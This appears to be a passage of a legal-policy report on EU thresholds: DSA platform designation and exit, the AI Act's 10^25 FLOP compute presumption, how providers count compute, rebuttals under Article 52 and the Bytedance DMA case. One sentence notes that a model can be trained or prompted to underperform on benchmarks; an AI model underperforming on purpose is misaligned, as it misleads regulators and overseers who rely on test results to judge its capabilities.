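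Pornhub reported 33 million users in early 2023. In December of that year, the Commission found that it had more than 45 million and designated it, along with Stripchat and XVideos. Unless Pornhub's audience had grown substantially in those months, the true figure was at least a third higher than the published one. XVideos, a similar site, reports 160 million users, which makes 33 million look low but does not show how Pornhub counted its users.

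Pornhub's operator, Aylo Freesites, told the General Court in November 2025 that the Commission had relied on flawed data when it designated the platform (Brandstätter, 2025, *Pornhub asks EU judges to overturn its VLOP status*). Outsiders cannot easily judge this claim, because the Commission's list still marks the decision as "not yet available" almost three years after the designation. The case was pending in October 2026.

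Stripchat's case suggests how such a dispute may end. Its owner, Technius, objected to the Commission's use of data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb, according to *Statement in Intervention* (Husovec, 2024), which was written for ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group that supported the Commission. The court still accepted the Commission's method, which had put the audience at nearly twice Technius's own count. Aylo may have different objections to the data, but it can no longer assume that the judges will distrust an outside estimate.

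The messaging app Telegram reportedly put its EU users at about 41 million in early 2024, 4 million below the threshold, and it is not on the Commission's list. Different counting methods could easily produce a gap of that size. But private messaging does not count towards the threshold, so the Commission needs to know how many people see Telegram's public channels and groups. Traffic firms can estimate visits to an open website like Pornhub, but they probably cannot see which parts of an app people open, so the Commission depends much more on what Telegram discloses.

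Enforcement is also weaker below the threshold. The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, but Peers notes that national authorities enforce the DSA against everyone else. A company wrongly counted as small is therefore supervised mainly by one national regulator. The Commission can still designate the company if it can find other information to support the decision.

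Self-reporting has worked well for services clearly above or below the user threshold, and less well for those near it. The Commission can make up for this by using other information when outsiders can measure a service's audience.

### Leaving the list

The Commission must end a designation if a service stays below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year. The duties stop four months after the Commission notifies the company. Like designation, termination depends on the number of users, so the company does not have to show that its service has become safer.

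Leaving the regime takes much longer than entering it. Suppose a platform with 50 million monthly users falls to 40 million in January and stays there. Its six-month average is exactly 45 million at the end of March, which still meets the threshold, and drops below it at the end of April. The required uninterrupted year below the threshold ends the following April. Even if the Commission acts at once, the duties last until the end of August, 20 months after the fall began. If the average reaches 45 million again during the year, the year restarts. The delay prevents a service near the threshold from moving in and out of the regime every few months, and it means that a brief dip in users does not end the duties.

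Stripchat is the only service on the European Commission's list to have lost its designation this way. The Commission ended the designation on 27 May 2025, and the extra duties lapsed that September. Because a service must first stay below the threshold for a full year, Stripchat must have been below it since May 2024 at the latest. Its duties began in about April 2024, so it had them for some 17 months and was below the threshold for at least 16 of those. It must also have lost more than a quarter of the 62 million users the Commission had counted, unless the Commission changed how it counts users.

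Technius continued its lawsuit, and the court ruled in October 2026 that the company still had an interest in the outcome, probably because ending a designation does not undo its past effects. On the day the Commission ended Stripchat's designation, it opened an investigation into the site, and it issued preliminary findings in March 2026. If the court had annulled the original designation, the Commission would have lost its basis for applying the extra duties to the earlier period. Those duties had ended a year before the judgment, although Punto Informatico concluded from it that Stripchat must now meet them. The site remains under the DSA's ordinary rules for platforms, with Cyprus as its main supervisor, and the Commission would have to designate it again if its audience returned to 45 million.

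## High-impact capabilities and the training-compute presumption

The DSA's extra duties apply to a platform because of its own audience, but whether the AI Act's extra duties apply to a model depends partly on what other companies have built. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so an unchanged model can stop meeting the definition if a rival releases a much better one.

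The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) adopt this reading. In the Commission's view, the level of capabilities the term refers to will change as models improve. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The bar for high-impact capabilities has already risen considerably. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standardised tests) into a capability score. OpenAI's GPT-4, one of the most advanced models of early 2023, scores 126. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out about eight months apart, differ by 8 points.

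Article 3(64) does not specify how close to the top a model must be. On a strict reading, a model two points behind the leader does not match it, so only one or two models would qualify at any time. The Commission asks whether a model is "amongst the most advanced models", which suggests a larger group of unspecified size. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends using compute to pick out the top 10 to 20 models. A regulator could probably manage that many, though the Act does not require this number.

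### Capability is the test, compute the evidence

Article 51(1) classifies a model as a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The presumption in Article 51(2) concerns only the first condition. In Prighter's copy of the Act, it applies when a model's cumulative training compute is "greater than" 10^25 FLOP.

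Compute is therefore evidence of capability and not part of the definition, so a model below the threshold can still have high-impact capabilities.

Under the first route, a model joins the systemic-risk class as soon as it meets the condition, without a decision by anyone, whereas a platform has no extra duties until the Commission designates it. On paper, the provider of a model that matches the best in the world after only 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training therefore has the extra duties at once. But when the Commission published its guidelines, it had not yet specified the tools for measuring high-impact capabilities. The guidelines also require providers to notify the Commission only if they cross the compute threshold or heavily modify an existing systemic-risk model. A provider below the threshold would probably do nothing until the Commission designated its model.

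### What providers have to count

Under recital 111, as the European Commission reproduces it, cumulative compute includes the compute used for activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the long initial training on a huge body of data), fine-tuning (later, more specialised training) and the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model).

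The Commission's guidelines turn this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. They also give examples:

| Activity | Counts? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters, in pre-training or later | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including samples the developer throws away |
| Training other models whose weights (learned parameters) the developer merges into this one | Yes |
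| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the model, including for safety | No |
| Experiments that only teach the developer's staff something | No |
| Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No |

If a developer generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best 10, it counts the computation for all 100. Erben and colleagues would exclude the computation used to generate most synthetic data, because a developer can reuse the data for other models like any other dataset, though they acknowledge that recital 111 mentions synthetic data generation.

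The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so later training, including training after release, adds to the compute total. A model that launches at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later receives another 3 × 10^24 crosses the threshold while already on the market.

Providers may choose any method of estimation that they judge accurate to within 30 percent. The guidelines describe two. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they run in seconds (L), their peak speed in FLOP per second (H) and the share of that peak they actually reach (U):

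C = N × L × H × U

The architecture-based method counts the operations that the model's design requires. For many language models, it comes down to a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. About two are needed to process the token, and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

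### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the threshold. A more detailed calculation by Erben and colleagues, which accounts for the length of the training texts, gave 4.06 × 10^25, so the short formula was only about 6 percent too low.

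The hardware method gives a plausible cross-check. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 percent of that peak, they would have passed 10^25 operations on the eighteenth day and reached 3.8 × 10^25 after about 67 days, which is a normal length for such a run.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a larger model with a much smaller total. It has 671 billion parameters but uses a "mixture-of-experts" design, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. About 37 billion parameters are active at a time, and the training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens:

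6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting only active parameters puts DeepSeek-V3 at a third of the threshold. The European Commission's formula counts total parameters, but the Commission gives it for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Applied to DeepSeek-V3, that definition would give 6 × 10^25, far above the threshold. Erben and colleagues explain that only active parameters should count in a mixture-of-experts model. The inactive parameters take no part in the calculation, so there is a sound reason to exclude them, but it means that a design choice can reduce the count by a factor of 18 without making the model any smaller.

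### When a modified model counts as new

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that adapts another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than enough to train a new model above the threshold from scratch.

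An adapter that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it is not. The 10^23 figure comes from the Commission's separate test for general-purpose models, which generally covers models trained with more than that amount of compute that can generate language, images or video.

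If a company makes a new model by further training a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the new model has high-impact capabilities too. If the original model is below the compute threshold, the compute used to train it and the compute used for the further training seem to be added together. For example, a company that trained DeepSeek-V3 with another 7 × 10^24 FLOP would have a model with a total of about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the 10^25 FLOP threshold for the presumption.

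The one-third test measures the compute used to modify a model, which can be a poor guide to the modification's effect. Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu 405B. In one stage of its development, the research institute AllenAI used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP to teach the model to prefer better answers, whereas training the original model took about 4 × 10^25. The average improvement was small, but Erben and colleagues warn that techniques that use so little compute can significantly strengthen particular capabilities, including some that matter for systemic risk. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test for now.

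### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can quantify it early, and outsiders can verify it. Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, which makes the same case with more reservations.

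Developers can measure compute fairly well. In a comparison of 23 models that Erben and colleagues cite, the two estimation methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference doesn't matter for a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP but could matter for one near the threshold. The Commission's 30 percent margin can also matter near the threshold, since a provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring both estimates, partly because a large discrepancy could reveal under-reporting.

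Training compute is harder for outsiders to estimate because many developers no longer publish the necessary information. Epoch AI therefore sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark results, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Commission can demand documents from providers. Cloud companies could confirm how much computing a customer used, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues doubt that the Act authorises the Commission to demand their records.

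The best argument for using compute is that the figure is available early. A large training run costs so much that a developer has to plan it, and Erben and colleagues think that developers typically know one to three weeks before pre-training begins that they will cross the threshold. Benchmarks can't be run until the model exists, and user counts come later still. The argument is weaker if developers update models continuously instead of training each one in a single large run, because there is then no obvious moment when they commit to crossing the threshold.

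Other metrics also have problems. Benchmark scores measure capability more directly, but they change with the wording of a question, and a developer can train or prompt a model to underperform. A monetary threshold would be easier for the public to understand, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million. But the price of computing falls every year, and accountants could disagree about which salaries and experiments to include.

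### Does compute still indicate capability?

Over the long run, the correlation is strong. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs led to better predictions of text. But the AI Act needs compute to separate the most advanced models of a given year from the rest, which is a harder test. These are some of Epoch AI's figures:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
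|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (July version) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 146 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

xAI's Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 came out in the same month. Grok 4 used about 100 times as much training compute but scored less than two points higher on capability, well within the margin of error. Epoch calls its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative, but even if it were five times too high, the presumption would cover Grok 4 and not Qwen3, although their capability scores barely differ.

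The table shows that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can come close to the best models of the previous few months. It does not show that compute no longer matters. Epoch has no compute estimates for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7, which all scored above 156 in the first half of 2026 and may well have been trained with far more compute than any model in the table.

One reason is that training has become more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that better techniques and data cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer in January 2026 could have matched GPT-4 with roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, used more than that, but only about a quarter of GPT-4's compute, and scored 22 points higher than GPT-4. The presumption covers GPT-4 and not Kimi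 K2.5, although Kimi K2.5 seems closer to meeting the definition of high-impact capabilities.

Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability. A developer can pass on some of a large model's abilities to a smaller one by training it on the large model's outputs. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the large model does not count towards the smaller model's total, even though it contributed to the smaller model's abilities. If the large model took 10^26 FLOP and the smaller one took 5 × 10^24, the smaller model is below the threshold unless generating private training data for it used enough compute to make up the difference. This exclusion is probably unavoidable, because a developer often cannot know how much compute went into somebody else's model. Erben and colleagues mention one public dataset whose creators used 17 different models,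 many with undisclosed compute.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from the ones that succeed, raises a different problem. Its compute counts toward the threshold, but a small amount can add a lot of capability. DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on training after pre-training, according to Erben and colleagues, who judge the gain in reasoning to have been disproportionately large. R1 matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 with a total of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch's estimate for R1's May 2025 version.

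The short formula can also badly underestimate the compute used in reinforcement learning, because it counts the computation for learning from answers but not for producing them. In an extreme example, AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move during training and only 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would have missed more than 99 percent of the computation. Providers of language models that rely heavily on reinforcement learning would do better to use the hardware method.

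Finally, a model can perform better if it computes for longer when somebody uses it, for example by working through a problem in many steps before answering. This computation does not count towards the threshold. Erben and colleagues consider the exclusion reasonable because the businesses that use a model often decide how long it computes, and a threshold for developers cannot depend on their customers' choices. But the same amount of training computation can therefore correspond to quite different levels of performance.

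The researcher Sara Hooker has argued that the relationship between compute and capability is too uncertain for regulation. Erben and colleagues reply that the threshold need not be perfect, because the Commission can designate a capable model below it. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects on principle that single-dimension thresholds depart from technological neutrality, the idea that a law should not favour one technique over another. The mixture-of-experts design seems a good example, since two equally capable models can fall on different sides of the threshold because their developers built them differently.

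Hooker's objection is strongest for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, because falling below that threshold is a much weaker sign of limited capability than it was in 2023. The reply to Hooker works only if the Commission actually designates such models. For models above the threshold, the training compute at least shows that the developer had the money and ambition to build a leading model, and the provider can still rebut the presumption.

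### Which models are above the threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The list ends in mid-2025, so the current number must be higher. It includes Llama 3.1 405B, several generations of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, and two models from the French company Mistral, estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models also reached 10^25 FLOP, because its estimates were too uncertain or the developers had disclosed too little.

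Not all 33 models can be among the most advanced. Inflection reported 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, which may not be "greater than" the threshold, depending on how the company rounded. Three of the 33 (OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3) generate video, and it is not obvious how to compare their capabilities with those of a language model.

Most of the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were below the threshold at the start of 2026. Epoch AI puts Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 4.2 × 10^24. It has no estimate for two later Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 scored 152 in April 2026, higher than any model in the table above. If Moonshot built K2.6 on top of K2.5, it would have had to add 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three-quarters of K2.5's total, in three months for the presumption to apply to K2.6.

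Whether the presumption wrongly misses these models depends on how closely a model must match the most advanced ones, which Article 3(64) does not define. Epoch found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, in the first part of 2026. On a strict reading, a model four months behind does not match the most advanced, but neither do most of the 33 models above the threshold.

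### Changing the threshold

Under Article 51(3), the Commission must adopt delegated acts "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, but it has considerable room to decide when a change is necessary. The July 2025 guidelines describe such acts as future measures and still give 10^25 FLOP as the current figure. Because of the AI Omnibus, anyone who relies on the exact wording of Articles 51 and 52 should check the consolidated text.

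The Act gives two examples of relevant developments, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but does not make clear whether the threshold should go up or down in response. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But more efficient hardware makes compute cheaper, so more models exceed any given figure, which is a reason to raise it.

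To keep covering models as capable as those it covered in August 2024, when the Act entered into force, the threshold should by now have fallen to about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, if training becomes three times more efficient each year. Erben and colleagues report that the compute behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. To keep pace with the largest training runs at that rate, the threshold should instead have risen to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 400 times the first figure.

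Article 3(64) supports raising the threshold because it compares a model with the most advanced models, not with those of 2024. A higher threshold would also limit the regulator's workload. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number above the current threshold of 10^25 FLOP would be larger.

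Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. Their study does not represent the Commission's position, and the recommendation has a serious weakness. Epoch estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the proposed threshold would have excluded it on the day of its release but included Grok 4, which used nearly eight times as much compute and scored lower.

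The same study considers tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's size. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That would have covered GPT-5 and excluded GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, which fits the definition of high-impact capabilities much better. But developers would not know the threshold in advance, and a company could raise it for everyone by announcing a very large run.

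Neither option would bring Kimi K2.5 under the presumption. Lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP would, but it would also bring in older and weaker models. Article 51(3) also allows the Commission to supplement the Act's benchmarks and indicators, so it could keep a compute threshold for large training runs and add a benchmark score for efficient models. It would then learn about efficient models only after their developers had trained and tested them, but would no longer depend on compute alone to find them.

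## Notifying a model and rebutting the presumption

Article 52(1) of the AI Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after its model meets the compute threshold or the provider learns that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the two-week period will usually start before training does.

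In its guidelines, the European Commission tells providers to estimate their compute before pre-training begins. A company that decides on 1 March to do a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has until 15 March to notify the Commission, even if it won't release the model until the autumn. A company that expects to use less compute than the threshold has to track its total, including after release, and notify the Commission if it no longer expects to stay below the threshold.

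Recital 112 explains that early notice lets the AI Office prepare for a model before it reaches the market. The recital describes this as especially important for open-source models, because it may be harder to make a provider comply after release.

The notification can be short. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* call for the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. Under the guidelines, providers contact the AI Office by email.

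### What a provider can argue

Article 52(2) lets the provider attach to its notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". The word "exceptionally" suggests that the legislators expected most models above the threshold to keep the extra duties. The reference to characteristics means the arguments should concern the model, not matters such as the provider's good intentions or small budget.

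The European Commission wants to see benchmark results. If the model does not exist yet, the provider can submit forecasts, such as extrapolations from smaller models' results. The guidelines also strongly advise providers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the model's design, its training data and the tools it will be able to use. The Commission weighs all this against how far the compute figure exceeds the threshold. The provider of a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP therefore starts with a better case than the provider of one at 5 × 10^26.

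Safety measures do not count toward rebutting the presumption, whether the provider has already taken them or only plans to. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which its provider must keep assessing and mitigating. This seems right, because if safeguards could take a model out of the class, its provider would no longer have a duty to maintain them.

It is less clear what counts as a safety measure. Suppose one developer trains its model to refuse questions about dangerous viruses, and another removes virology from its model's training data. The refusals are plainly a safety measure, but the missing knowledge looks more like a characteristic of the model, and the guidelines list data curation among the facts relevant to capability. Still, if the second model matched the best in the world at everything else, the gap in its knowledge would probably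 not be enough to rebut the presumption.

### Capability or risk

The presumption and the rebuttal do not match. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, but Article 52(2) requires the provider to show that the model presents no systemic risks. The rebuttal also applies to a model that "meets the condition" of having high-impact capabilities, and the provider must explain why it should escape classification "although it meets that requirement". Taken literally, the provider concedes that its model is among the most capable and argues only about risk.

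Under the literal reading, a provider has no obvious way to raise the most natural objection, that its model isn't very capable, so it could not contest what the law presumes. The European Commission avoids this result by relying on Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. A model without those capabilities cannot present a systemic risk under the Act, so a provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model lacks them. The law firm Freshfields also describes the rebuttal this way.

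The guidelines also leave room for the literal argument, in which a provider accepts that its model has high-impact capabilities but denies that it presents systemic risks. They rule out safeguards as an argument but give no example of one that would succeed. The provider of a video generator might have the best case. Its model could match the most advanced video models and still be no help to anyone attacking a power grid, because it produces only video. But the provider would also have to address disinformation, which would be much harder.

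The Act therefore seems to let a provider argue either that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or that the model poses no systemic risk. The provider should not have to succeed on both arguments, because a model without high-impact capabilities by definition has no systemic risk.

### A weak model and a little-used one

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold, but it scores only 130 on Epoch AI's capability scale, slightly above GPT-4 and 36 points below GPT-6 Astra. If capability is the test, the company has a strong rebuttal. It can show that its model is far less capable than the most advanced models, and the compute figure is not high enough to cast much doubt on the scores.

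The same scores would help less if the company had to argue about risk alone, because an average can hide one dangerous strength, such as skill at finding flaws in software. The capability argument has the same problem to a lesser degree, because Article 3(64) does not specify whether a model must match the leading models in every area or only in some. A careful provider would submit separate results for the areas that worry the Commission most.

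The company's bigger difficulty is that it had to notify before training, when it had only forecasts. Those forecasts probably won't help it rebut the presumption, since few companies spend millions on a model they expect to be mediocre. If training goes badly, the company learns this months after the notification. Article 52(2) allows arguments "with its notification" and does not mention later ones. The Commission could still consider new test results, which would be sensible, but the Act does not clearly oblige it to.

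Suppose another company also uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP but trains its model so well that it matches GPT-6 Astra. The model has only 300 business customers. The capability argument fails because the number of customers has no bearing on what the model can do.

An argument that few users mean low risk would probably fail as well. Under Article 3(65), reach is one of two ways in which a model can have a significant impact on the EU market. The other is through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm, which a single customer could cause by using a very capable model to attack a hospital network. The company would also have to explain why having 300 customers is a characteristic of the model, when that number could rise to 300,000 within weeks without any change to the model. A provider that notifies before training has no users at all, so the same argument would be available for almost every new model.

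### The Commission's answer

Under Article 52(3), the Commission must reject a provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider has not demonstrated the absence of systemic risks. The Commission promises to give the provider access to the file and, before any rejection, to send it a draft so that it can respond. The final decision must include reasons, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

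Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision. The provider's duties begin when the model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and submitting a rebuttal does not suspend them. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, without retroactive effect. A provider whose rebuttal succeeds after eight months must still evaluate the model and mitigate its risks during those months. Providers therefore gain nothing by dragging out a weak case, but any delay by the Commission keeps a provider with a good case under these duties for longer.

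An acceptance can also be temporary. The provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the Commission turns out to have relied on seriously incomplete or misleading information. If the mediocre model gained 25 points from a few months of reinforcement learning, for example, its provider would have to notify the Commission again, and the Commission could reverse its decision. The Commission can also designate the model under the criteria in Annex XIII even after accepting the rebuttal.

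### *Bytedance v Commission*

No published judgment seems to interpret Article 52, but the EU courts have considered a very similar rebuttal under the DMA. That law puts special duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three tests. The company must have at least 7.5 billion euros in yearly EU turnover or 75 billion euros in market value, have a service with at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and have had those user numbers for three years. The company can rebut the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it "exceptionally" does not fit the description of a gatekeeper.

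ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tried to rebut the presumption in July 2023. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU, but ByteDance argued that its market value came mainly from China and that people who used TikTok also used rival networks. The Commission rejected the arguments without opening a market investigation, the DMA's procedure for examining a serious rebuttal in depth. The General Court of the European Union upheld the decision on 17 July 2024.

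The court held that, to require an investigation, a company's arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is open to question. It rejected ByteDance's claim that doubts about the presumption, or evidence that looked sufficient at first sight, should be enough. But a company does not have to disprove the presumption conclusively, and it can use non-quantitative arguments if they relate directly to the thresholds.

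The standard is high, but companies have met it. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* reports that the Commission accepted Samsung's arguments about its web browser outright. After market investigations, the Commission also decided not to designate Apple's iMessage or Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service, though Opera is challenging the outcome for Microsoft.

ByteDance appealed, and on 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi advised the Court of Justice, in a non-binding opinion, to dismiss the appeal. According to Schrepel (2026), *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, Biondi would keep the high standard and require "genuinely compelling" arguments. Biondi adds that the Commission must open an investigation when a company meets this standard, although the DMA's wording is "may".

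The Commission has already borrowed from the DMA in its AI Act guidelines, taking the sentence on the burden of proof almost word for word from a DMA recital. Under the guidelines, it also considers whether a provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. That word appears in the DMA's rebuttal clause but not in Article 52 of the AI Act.

That difference matters because the General Court based its high standard on two words, "exceptionally" and "manifestly", and the AI Act has only "exceptionally". According to Schrepel, Biondi calls the General Court's use of "exceptionally" "unfortunate". If the Court of Justice agrees, the standard may depend mainly on "manifestly", which the AI Act lacks. Schrepel also searched 1,061 judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in *Bytedance*. The standard therefore looks like an interpretation of the DMA's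 wording, not a general rule that courts apply to presumptions.

The Commission's borrowed wording may, however, be more generous to providers than the text of the Act. Under the DMA, a company that calls the presumption into question can get the Commission to investigate further. Article 52 has no such intermediate step, so the Commission may have to make a final decision based on one submission. The test in Article 52(3) is whether the provider managed to "demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risks. Read strictly, this requires more than casting serious doubt on a presumption.

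The DMA's rules on timing fit AI models badly. Schrepel reports that, in Biondi's view, a company must submit all its rebuttal evidence with the notification. This is demanding but workable for a company like ByteDance, which was describing a service that was years old. An AI provider may be describing a model it has not yet trained, so the same rule would exclude the best evidence, which is how the finished model performs.

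The two laws also differ in what a rebuttal must address. The DMA refers to the "circumstances" in which a service operates, which can include how it competes and how people use it, while the AI Act refers to the model's "specific characteristics". ByteDance could at least argue about its users' habits, whereas the provider with 300 customers would struggle to show that use is relevant.

*Bytedance* therefore supports placing the burden of proof on the provider and requiring it to do more than raise doubts. It is weaker authority for the precise standard of proof. A court that applied the DMA's timing rule to untrained models would need a separate justification.

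### How the Commission learns of a model

All this assumes that the provider notifies the European Commission. If it does not, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the provider, and the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. A provider therefore cannot legally postpone its duties by staying silent, but the Commission has to find out about the model before it can act. The AI Office monitors the market, and a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Office alerts.

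Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office expects to rely first on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when the discussions prove insufficient.

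The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. This suggests that the AI Office had already formed a view of which providers had such models, whether from notifications or from its own research.

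When the Commission requests information, it still depends on the provider's answer. In November 2026 three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised this problem in an open letter to the EU's national leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their argument that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

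The letter's point about compute is a good one, but mainly for models near the threshold. Nobody would believe a model with 50 times the threshold's compute was below it. But suppose a developer uses 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and declares 8 × 10^24. The true figure is 1.9 times the declared one. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark results are off by more than that on average, so the Commission could not use them to expose the false declaration with any confidence. It would need records of the chips the developer used and how long they ran, preferably from someone other than the developer.

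False test results matter most in a rebuttal, because a provider that wants to leave the systemic-risk class benefits from low scores. The Commission can check the results by obtaining access to the model and running its own tests, but many rebuttals will arrive before the model exists. In those cases, it can only examine the provider's forecast and compare it with the finished model later.

Older models add to the uncertainty. Wilson Sonsini notes that providers that placed models on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. One of these models, Llama 3.1 405B, is well above the compute threshold.

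### The list of systemic-risk models

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) does not contain such a list or mention a rebuttal. But the page dates from 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duty to notify began to apply, so it does not show whether the Commission has since published a list or decided a rebuttal. Unofficial lists of models with high estimated compute do not show this either, because only the Commission knows which notifications it has received and which arguments it has accepted.

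Even a complete official list would reveal little about rebuttals. A model would be missing from it if its provider had rebutted the presumption, or if the provider had never notified the Commission and the Commission had not noticed the model. Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on providers' arguments. Without those decisions, other providers cannot learn how far behind the most advanced models a model must be for a rebuttal to succeed.

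An official list would also be the simplest way for companies that adapt other companies' models to find out whether the original is a systemic-risk model. They need to know this when they cannot estimate the original's training compute, because the original's status then determines which threshold applies to the modification.

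## Annex XIII: designating a model below the compute threshold

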